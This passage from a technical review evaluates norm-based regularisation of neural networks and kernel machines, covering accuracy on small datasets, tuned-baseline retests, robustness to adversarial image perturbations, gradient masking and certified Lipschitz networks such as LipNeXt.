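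In paired tests on ten subsets, the two penalties together beat both weight decay with augmentation and either penalty alone, at both training-set sizes. This is the clearest evidence in the 2019 experiments for combining several lower bounds. The loss-gradient penalty with augmentation reached 95.05% on the original 300 digits, but training became unstable on some of the other subsets, and its advantage over weight decay with augmentation was not significant. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the selected penalty weights were too large.

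### Protein sequences

Biologists often want to know whether a protein belongs to a superfamily, a group of proteins with a common evolutionary origin, even when its sequence is quite different from those of known members. Bietti and colleagues built 102 such tasks from a public database, each with 100 training sequences, half of them members. For each task, they withheld one whole family within the superfamily from training and used it as the positive test examples, so the network had to recognise members of a family it had not seen.

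They encoded each sequence as a table with one column per position, where a single 1 in each column marks which of the 20 amino acids occurs there. Augmentation gave each amino acid a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one chosen at random. The score, auROC50, measures how well the network ranks members above non-members in the part of the ranking with few false positives, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

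| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.544 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 0.488 | 0.554 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| Output-gradient penalty | 0.566 | 0.598 |
| Perturbation penalty | 0.577 | 0.611 |
| Projection | 0.583 | 0.615 |
| Perturbation penalty + projection | 0.631 | 0.639 |

These are the largest relative gains in the 2019 experiments. Augmentation raises the score by 0.112 with weight decay but by only 0.008 with the best combination, so the penalties provide most of the gain that augmentation would. Random substitutions are a cruder form of augmentation than flipping a photograph, because some would change a real protein's function.

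Paired tests across tasks confirmed that adding projection improved on the perturbation penalty alone, although the result was only borderline with augmentation (p = 0.05). The perturbation penalty may do better than the gradient penalties because a gradient penalty measures steepness only at valid encodings, whereas perturbations also reach points between them. Bietti and colleagues think these perturbations may cover other possible sequences.

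Each task had too few sequences for separate tuning to be practical, so Bietti and colleagues chose one group of settings on the first 51 tasks and reported scores on the other 51. Some test sequences also appear in the tuning tasks, possibly with different labels. They trained new networks for each task, so the overlap could affect the scores only through the choice of a few settings, and any inflation is probably small. However, tasks that share sequences are not fully independent, so the paired tests may look more conclusive than they are.

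### The labels used for tuning

The size of the validation set is a more serious weakness. The smaller CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 validation images, ten times the number of training images, and the digit experiments used 10,000 validation digits for as few as 300 training digits. Anyone with 11,000 labelled images would train on most of them. Without augmentation, going from 1,000 to 5,000 training images raised the accuracy of VGG-11 with weight decay by 14.6 points, about five times the best gain from any penalty with 1,000 images.

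Bietti and colleagues say they assumed a reasonably large validation set because they wanted to study each method's potential. Their main results therefore estimate how well the penalties work when good settings are already known. To see how much this assumption matters, they also selected settings using only 1,000 validation images. The next table shows the effect on VGG-11 with 1,000 training images and no augmentation.

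| Method | 10,000 validation images | 1,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95 | 43.42 |
| Projection | 46.70 | 46.49 |
| Output-gradient penalty | 46.37 | 46.10 |
| Loss-gradient penalty + projection | 46.88 | 45.11 |
| Perturbation penalty + projection | 46.72 | 45.14 |
| PGD + projection | 46.66 | 46.79 |

The single methods still outperform weight decay, but two of the combinations lose more than 1.5 points. These losses are plausible, because combinations have more settings to choose and a smaller validation set ranks the candidates less reliably. But using 1,000 validation images doubles the number of labels needed.

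A realistic test would take its validation images from the small training set, which would make tuning very noisy. With 200 validation images, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains from penalties. *Twin* (2024) proposes a way to choose the learning rate and weight decay without a validation set, and its tests include small image datasets. A norm penalty would add at least one more setting to tune.

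### A retest against a tuned baseline

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared eight published methods for small datasets with an ordinary network trained on the standard classification loss. Most of their six datasets had 50 training images per class. For each method and dataset, they took the realistic approach of tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings on about 40% of the training images, then retraining on all of them.

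The comparison included one method from the 2019 work, the loss-gradient penalty, because it had been among the best on ResNet-18. It came last on average, with 55.5% accuracy compared with 67.9% for the tuned ordinary network. On ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 without near-duplicates between training and test images, it scored 51.0% and the ordinary network scored 58.2%.

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, extended the comparison to ten methods and up to three training splits per dataset, but dropped the largest dataset. They also added an untuned network with settings commonly used for large datasets. The next table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over classes, for networks that all used augmentation.

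| Dataset | Untuned network | Loss-gradient penalty | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 53.2 | 51.9 | 70.8 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 57.3 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 83.5 | 81.5 | 90.6 |
| CLaMM (medieval handwriting) | 48.1 | 65.1 | 70.2 |
| Average | 57.7 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

On average, the penalised network scored 4 points higher than the untuned network but 8 points lower than the tuned one. A researcher who compared it only with default settings would conclude that the penalty works. The penalty also slowed training on one graphics processor from 189 images per second to 28 and raised memory use from 2.2 to 12 gigabytes.

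The two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence. The penalty's scores on the bird, skin and handwriting datasets are the same in both to two decimal places, which suggests that Brigato and colleagues reused them instead of repeating the runs.

The tuned networks used much stronger weight decay than usual. Brigato and colleagues list one example per dataset, with values from 0.0022 to 0.063, while the largest value in the 2019 search on CIFAR-10 was 0.002. Bietti and colleagues may therefore have compared their penalties with too weak a baseline. These values are only roughly comparable, because the best weight decay also depends on the architecture, learning rate and batch size. But the tuned network reached 55.2% on ciFAIR-10 with 500 training images, almost the same as the best VGG-11 result in 2019, which used 1,000 images, augmentation and two forms of regularisation.

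### What the retest leaves open

Brigato and colleagues did not test the output-gradient penalty, the perturbation penalty or projection, so they did not retest the methods that did best on digits and proteins. They also changed the conditions for the one penalty they did test. They switched off weight decay, which they treated as an alternative to the penalty, and switched on batch normalisation because the penalty gave extremely low accuracy without it.

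Batch normalisation may have put the penalty at a disadvantage. During training, it makes each image's output depend on the other images in the mini-batch, so the gradient no longer measures sensitivity to that image alone. Batch normalisation would also undermine projection, because it rescales a layer's output and so almost cancels the effect of multiplying the layer's weights by a constant. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalisation layers themselves limit a network's capacity. If so, a norm penalty may have less effect when they are present. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) nevertheless combines normalisation with a penalty on the margin's gradient with respect to the normalisation layers' outputs, reasoning that normalisation controls the size of those outputs and the penalty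 controls how sensitive the margin is to them.

Switching off weight decay may also matter. On small subsets of MNIST, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that combining weight decay, dropout and a penalty on the Jacobian (the matrix of all the outputs' gradients with respect to the input) improved accuracy. A fairer retest would tune weight decay alongside the RKHS-norm penalty. If that penalty is useless, tuning could then set its weight close to zero and recover the ordinary network.

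Earlier studies found that related penalties helped. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) reports consistent gains on image tasks, especially with little training data. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent did not find solutions that are flat at the training points but steep elsewhere.

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applied a Jacobian penalty to each layer of a residual network. The penalty improved accuracy with both 2,500 and 10,000 training images, and the gain was larger with 2,500. In another experiment, the penalty cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 61.5 to 23.8 points, but test accuracy rose only from 46.75% to 47.51%. Most of the reduction therefore came from fitting the training images less closely. The gap and accuracy figures must come from different stages of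 training, because adding the unpenalised network's gap to its test accuracy gives a training accuracy above 100%.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still presents Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty as a way to improve generalisation. But given the tuned-baseline results, a new claim that such a penalty helps generalisation needs a comparison, on the same small dataset, with weight decay tuned over a wide range.

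### Augmentation, additional data and pretrained networks

Weight decay can also hurt performance when its strength is wrong. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) found that networks trained with augmentation alone generally outperformed those that also used weight decay and dropout, and that the gap grew as the training set shrank. It suggests this was because the regularisation settings came from experiments on the full dataset. In a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), with 40 photographs each of cats and trucks, a fixed weight decay of 0.01 gave 75.9% validation accuracy, lower than with no regularisation, while augmentation gave 80.6%.

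*On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) tried twelve weight decay values on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of the images at high resolution. The best value depended on the architecture, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was much more sensitive to the choice than a CNN. Adding low-resolution versions of other images to the training set worked better than any of these values.

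When no more images are available, one can create variations of the existing ones. *HydraMix* (2025) trains on small datasets without pretraining by mixing the features of several images, and treats this augmentation as the regulariser.

Pretraining on a large dataset often makes the choice of penalty less important. Brigato and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, continuing its training on each small dataset with the ordinary loss. It reached 75.9% on skin lesions, 94.2% on satellite images and 75.2% on medieval handwriting. These scores are 10 to 16 points above those of networks trained from scratch with the loss-gradient penalty, although the pretrained network could use only 3 of the 13 spectral bands in the satellite images.

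Pretraining is less useful when the new images look very different from photographs. On the handwriting dataset, Harmonic Networks, the best specialised method trained from scratch, scored 77.3%, two points more than the pretrained network, which still beat the tuned ordinary network by five points. Harmonic Networks builds its filters from fixed wave patterns and uses no norm penalty. Brigato and colleagues did not add a norm penalty during fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a pretrained network would benefit from one.

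## Results against adversarial inputs

A perturbation of length ε can change a network's output by at most ε‖f‖, so robustness to attack should be the most direct benefit of a norm penalty. The experiments only partly support this. Some of the most robust networks show no sign of a small RKHS norm. Among kernel machines, whose norm can be computed exactly, the choice of kernel affects robustness more than the penalty does.

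Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find harmful perturbations that the first one missed. The figure means little unless it is reported with the attack, the norm and ε.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops, for 300 epochs per network. For each method, they trained networks at increasing regularisation strengths and plotted each network's accuracy on unperturbed test images (its clean accuracy) against its accuracy under attack. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD, but used only five steps to search for perturbations during training. Readers can use the curves to compare methods at equal clean accuracy. If only two networks were compared, one might be more robust only because it gave up more clean accuracy.

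Under Euclidean attacks, adversarial training and the loss-gradient penalty performed best among networks that kept high clean accuracy. The loss-gradient penalty did better against small perturbations at weak settings, but adversarial training overtook it at strong settings. This fits the theory, because the gradient approximates the worst-case loss only when ε is small. The adversarial perturbation penalty became useful against large perturbations.

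Projection had done well on small training sets, but it did not produce robust networks on its own. One reason may be that its guarantee is weak. With a limit of τ = 0.8 on the reshaped filters, eleven 3 × 3 layers could still amplify a perturbation by a factor of about 15,000. Projection did help when Bietti and colleagues combined it with PGD training. Smaller values of τ could improve robustness to Euclidean attacks of length 1, but they lowered clean accuracy, probably because the networks could no longer fit the data well.

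Against pixelwise attacks, PGD training with pixelwise perturbations worked better than PGD training with Euclidean ones. The perturbation and output-gradient penalties gave some protection, even at large ε, although their derivation assumes Euclidean distance. Switching the gradient penalties from Euclidean length to the sum of absolute values made little difference. Bietti and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent may optimise the less smooth penalty poorly, or that both versions may limit the same kind of complexity on this dataset.

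These curves predate AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. The 40-step attack is also a longer version of the one used in PGD training, which may favour the PGD-trained networks. Large differences between methods, such as the failure of projection alone, are more likely than small ones to survive a stronger test.

### Robust networks without evidence of a small norm

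To see whether robust networks had small RKHS norms, Bietti and colleagues compared two computable quantities. The first, ‖f‖_δ, is the largest change in output that a search found by perturbing 1,000 fixed training images. The second is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which stands in for an upper bound on the RKHS norm.

In PGD-trained networks, ‖f‖_δ fell and the product rose as the training perturbations grew. The two quantities stayed closer together under the perturbation and output-gradient penalties. Bietti and colleagues suggest that PGD training may need a more complex function because it tries to separate whole balls of radius ε around the training images, not just the images.

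The product is a loose proxy for the RKHS norm, and rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function, so its rise does not prove that the norm rose. The comparison does show that PGD training made networks robust on many test images, but there is no evidence that it kept their norm small. Stability near the data was apparently enough on CIFAR-10, and the robust objective contains no term that would limit the norm elsewhere.

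The adversarial margin bound is most meaningful for the penalties that kept the two quantities closer together. For the output-gradient penalty, Bietti and colleagues plotted the distribution of training margins divided by ‖f‖_δ. With many training examples, the bound depends mainly on the share of examples whose normalised margin is below 2ε, where ε is the length of the perturbation. This threshold is 0.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 0.5.

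The curves for different penalty strengths crossed, because a weak penalty left fewer examples below the small thresholds and a strong penalty left fewer below the large ones. A weak penalty should therefore work better against small attacks and a strong one against large attacks, and the results on attacked test images followed this pattern. The agreement is only qualitative, because ‖f‖_δ can be far below the true norm.

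### Kernel machines, whose norm is exact

When a penalty fails on a deep network, the cause could be that the RKHS norm is the wrong quantity or that the proxy for it was poor. A kernel machine needs no proxy, which rules out the second explanation. Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with neural networks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended set of handwritten digits). For each type of model, they chose the settings with the best clean validation accuracy rather than tuning for robustness.

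The next table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack, then under pixelwise PGD attacks with ε = 8/255 and ε = 20/255. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger residual network, both with standard training. SVM and logistic regression refer to kernel machines trained with the hinge and logistic losses.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | QMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
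| WideResNet | 93.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 95.0 / 30.7 | 99.5 / 98.3 / 75.9 |
| LeNet | 90.5 / 26.9 / 0.2 | 95.5 / 87.3 / 57.6 | 98.9 / 96.4 / 79.7 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 / 50.7 / 8.3 | 93.1 / 83.0 / 49.5 | – |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 / 69.1 / 34.8 | 90.5 / 82.9 / 60.4 | – |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 / 66.3 / 30.4 | 92.6 / 86.7 / 69.5 | 98.2 / 96.5 / 89.6 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 / 73.0 / 48.2 | 92.3 / 85.1 / 62.6 | – |

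The kernel machines' advantage is largest on Fashion-MNIST. LeNet and the Laplacian SVM have almost the same clean accuracy, but at ε = 8/255 the SVM's accuracy is 69.1% and LeNet's is 26.9%. On KMNIST, both networks are more accurate than every kernel machine in the table at 8/255. At 20/255 the Laplacian machines lead, but the Gaussian SVM remains behind LeNet. Kernel machines therefore generally lose accuracy more slowly than the networks, but they are not more accurate at every attack size.

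The larger network was not more robust. WideResNet is more accurate than LeNet on clean images in all three datasets, but it falls behind at a perturbation size of 20/255 on KMNIST and QMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it is already far behind at 4/255, with 13.5% accuracy against LeNet's 55.7%.

Logistic regression withstood large attacks best, but lost some accuracy on clean inputs. On KMNIST at a pixelwise ε of 40/255, the version with a Gaussian kernel had 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. Both networks were trained against perturbations of 16/255, so this attack was two and a half times larger than those used in training. The paper gives two figures for the Gaussian SVM at this ε, 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in a table, which is a reason for some caution about the results for very large attacks.

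A test on individual images supports the same conclusion. Yadav and colleagues combined AutoAttack with a bisection search to estimate the smallest pixelwise perturbation that changes each prediction. For the median KMNIST image, this perturbation was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

The hyperparameter search for logistic regression covered the kernel's length scale and the learning rate, but not a ridge penalty. On separable data, the norm keeps growing for as long as training with the logistic loss continues. When training stopped therefore probably determined the limit on the norm, and may also explain the lower clean accuracy.

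### Why the ridge penalty changed so little

Yadav and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ in ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, holding the length scale fixed and attacking with PGD. Small and moderate values of λ barely changed robust accuracy. Much larger values improved accuracy under strong attacks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, but lowered clean accuracy. On SVHN, large values had no consistent benefit.

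The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix may explain this. In the paper's formula, α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, the penalty adds λ to the diagonal rather than nλ, as in the definition of kernel ridge regression above. Since K(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues average 1. A λ of 0.001 noticeably changes the fit only in directions with eigenvalues near or below 0.001, and a Laplacian kernel with a short length scale probably has few of these. For most small values of λ, the penalised function and its norm would then be nearly the same as without the penalty.

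At the other extreme, once λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, α is approximately y/λ. Increasing λ further divides all the scores by the same number. This lowers the norm but does not change the predicted classes or how any perturbation affects them. The penalty can affect robustness only between these extremes, where it changes the function's shape. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating a small norm as a goal in itself, but it does not show that robustness is unrelated to the ratio of margin to norm.

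Changing the kernel had a more visible effect. With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks, even where they lowered clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of length scale varied by dataset and was not always monotonic. When Yadav and colleagues moved in four steps from the Laplacian kernel to the smoother Gaussian one, robust accuracy fell on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN but showed no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

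The Laplacian kernel can give the more robust classifier even though its feature map stretches small distances without limit. An extreme case that shows how is a Laplacian kernel with a length scale of 0.05, the shortest in the ridge regression search, fitted to 60,000 training images with labels of +1 and −1. Unless two images are nearly identical, their kernel value is practically zero, so K is close to the identity matrix and the interpolant's norm is about √60,000 ≈ 245.

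Suppose the nearest correctly labelled training image lies at distance 6 from a test image, and no image with the other label is closer than 8. The score at the test image is about exp(−120), or 10⁻⁵². Dividing by the norm gives a normalised margin below 10⁻⁵⁴, so the RKHS argument guarantees essentially nothing. Yet no Euclidean perturbation shorter than 0.7 can change the prediction, because the term for the correct neighbour stays larger than all the terms for the other label combined. The classifier behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, and its robustness comes from the distances between images.

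The kernel machines in the experiments may not be this extreme, but the example shows that robustness in a kernel machine is not by itself evidence that a small norm produced it.

The adversarial training method for kernel machines, which adds a gradient term to the norm penalty, had a larger effect than the ridge penalty. On KMNIST, the resulting Gaussian classifier had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% accuracy under pixelwise PGD at 20/255. The norm term's weight was only 0.0001, so the gradient term probably accounts for most of the effect. Training took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet and half a minute for ordinary kernel ridge regression.

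### Harder images and other data

The kernel machines' advantage shrinks on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as deer against truck. In four of them, kernel machines were more robust than fully connected networks, by up to 4 points. LeNet, a CNN, matched the kernel machines under Euclidean attacks and did better under pixelwise ones. These results do not support the paper's claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than CNNs on CIFAR-10.

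Yadav and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel machine on SVHN with a recursive feature machine, which refits the kernel machine several times and rescales the input directions according to how strongly the predictions depend on them. The recursive feature machine had higher clean accuracy (82.5% versus 62.6%) but lower accuracy under pixelwise attacks with ε = 8/255 (21.3% versus 34.4%).

| Pixelwise ε on SVHN | Fixed Gaussian kernel (%) | Recursive feature machine (%) |
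|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |

More rounds of this feature learning also tended to lower robust accuracy on the other datasets. Deep networks learn their features too, so part of the kernel machines' advantage may come from a kernel that does not adapt to the data. If so, penalising a deep network's norm would not reproduce that part of the advantage.

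Results on tabular data were mixed. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that keeps each record valid, for instance by respecting the allowed values of a category. On Adult, a dataset of census records, a fully connected network kept 61.3% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, while kernel ridge regression kept 45.4%. On bank marketing records, kernel ridge regression did better, with 85.6% accuracy compared with 80.8% for the network.

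### When gradients mislead the attack

PGD can fail because a model is robust, or because the model's gradients do not lead to the harmful perturbations that exist. The second case is called gradient masking. For example, adding the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) to f(x) = x changes no value by more than 0.01. But the slope, which was 1 everywhere, now ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. An attack that follows the slope can get stuck, even though a slightly larger step in the right direction would still change the prediction.

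Yadav and colleagues found severe gradient masking in random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel. These approximations use randomly drawn waves, some of which have extremely high frequencies for this kernel. The researchers checked for masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the loss gradient by comparing the loss on either side of the current input along random directions. With 50,000 features on KMNIST and a pixelwise ε of 8/255, accuracy was 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA. At 20/255, it was 81.1% under PGD and 8.6% under SPSA, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

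The kernel machines in the first table passed this check in the cases Yadav and colleagues report. For Laplacian ridge regression on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, accuracy was 78.6% under SPSA and 66.3% under PGD, so PGD, which follows the gradient, was the stronger attack. This makes severe masking unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the SPSA attack was weak. For ridge regression, it used 16 random directions per estimate on images with 784 pixels, so the estimated slopes were noisy.

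Gradient penalties need the same kind of check, because a function can have a small gradient at every training example and still be steep between examples. AutoAttack provides this check by running several attacks that adjust their own step sizes, including one that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Yadav and colleagues ran only one component of it, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, alongside PGD and SPSA.

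### Input-gradient penalties on larger images

The loss-gradient penalty has since worked on ImageNet. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) compares it with adversarial training under pixelwise attacks, using the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. At ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, adversarial training was about 5% more robust than the best gradient-penalised networks, but took more than twice as long to train. The tests included attacks that don't use gradients, and found no sign that the penalty merely hides harmful perturbations. Clean accuracy again fell as the penalty got stronger.

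*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trains a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image network, with a penalty on the loss gradient at ordinary ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack with a pixelwise ε of 4/255, the network kept 51.58% accuracy, while one trained with the best adversarial method tested kept 56.12%. The penalised network therefore reached 92% of the other's robust accuracy without training on perturbed images. Its training took 60% of the computation of adversarial training with three PGD steps, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

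The remaining 4.5-point gap fits the pattern in the 2019 curves, where the gradient penalty came close to PGD training for small perturbations and fell behind for larger ones. The two comparisons use different datasets, architectures and attacks, so the agreement is only suggestive. The 56.12% figure is from 2024 and covers one architecture, so it may not be the best robust accuracy now available.

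Neither method measures or limits an RKHS norm. On images the network already classifies confidently, the loss gradient can be small even when the output changes steeply with the input. On ImageNet, the penalty works as an approximation to adversarial training that needs less computation. The theory of the multilayer convolutional kernel also does not cover the Swin Transformer, which uses attention where the kernel is built from convolutions.

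The output-gradient and perturbation penalties are closer to the RKHS argument because they give lower bounds on the norm of a smoothed convolutional network. The ImageNet results above are for the loss-gradient penalty, so they give little evidence about whether these two penalties would also work at that scale.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Spectral constraints have led to a separate line of work on networks whose design guarantees their Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these networks. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the guaranteed radius is margin/(√2 L), which has the same form as the radius based on the RKHS norm. Computing the guaranteed radius takes one run of the network and no attack.

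The usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which this radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Adversarial training provides only the upper bound. Its search during training may also miss the worst perturbation, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out.

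A known Lipschitz constant does not make a network robust unless the margins are also large. Suppose a classifier uses a single score with threshold zero. The scores f(x) = x and f(x) = x/2 both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and both put the boundary at x = 0. At x = 1, using L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 1 for the first, which is the true distance to the boundary, but only 0.5 for the second. The guarantee is exact when the score changes at a rate of 1 all the way to the boundary, so designers try to keep the slope at 1 instead of only keeping it at most 1.

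Orthogonal weight matrices serve this purpose because they preserve the length of every vector, so all their singular values equal 1. They amplify every direction equally, so a mismatch between the layers' most amplified directions no longer loosens the bound given by the product of spectral norms. Truncation, the method in the 2019 study, cuts the large singular values but leaves the small ones below 1.

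Keeping matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation, which limited the size of these networks. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and often underfitted even CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters with an update that takes less computation.

LipNeXt updates an orthogonal matrix X by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a matrix with Aᵀ = −A computed from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is too, whereas an ordinary gradient step would make X non-orthogonal. When the step is small, two to four terms after the identity in the power series for exp(A) are accurate enough. A singular value decomposition removes the accumulated error once per epoch, rather than after every step as in the 2019 projection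 method.

LipNeXt also drops convolutions. A filter with two neighbouring weights a and b multiplies a constant signal by a + b, and a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 by a − b. To preserve the length of both signals, a + b and a − b must each be 1 or −1, so a or b must be zero. The filter can then only shift the signal and perhaps change its sign. Hu and colleagues state the same result for two-dimensional filters on a single channel with wrap-around edges. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Its activation is a variant of the absolute value, which preserves more of the signal's length than ReLU does.

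With these changes, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean ε of 1 was up to 8% higher than with earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues also report the best clean and certified accuracy among such methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy kept improving with model size, whereas the gains from enlarging earlier designs levelled off quickly.

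Capping the Lipschitz constant is different from capping the RKHS norm. For a smoothed convolutional network, limits on the spectral norms imply a limit on the RKHS norm, but that limit can be extremely weak. Suppose the first layer has 27 orthogonal filters of length 1 for 3 × 3 colour patches, and both the kernel function and the activation are exp(u − 1). Each filter has a squared RKHS norm of at most 1, so the layer's total is at most 27. For a single second-layer filter of length 1, the bound on the squared norm is exp(26), or about 2 × 10¹¹.

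No such bound exists for LipNeXt, because the absolute value is not differentiable at zero and the network contains no ordinary convolutions. Its guarantee uses only the Lipschitz constant, which is enough to certify individual predictions, but the adversarial margin bound for new data needs the RKHS norm or another measure of complexity.

Other certified methods do not control the norm. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues note that it works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each prediction requires running the network many times. Formal verification can check an ordinary network after training, but a complete check is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

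The certified results also cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks on adversarially trained networks. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a certificate for Euclidean length 1 rules out all pixelwise attacks only up to about 0.66/255. Certified accuracy at a Euclidean ε of 1 therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy under AutoAttack at a pixelwise ε of 4/255, and a higher figure on one measure does not show that a defence is better.
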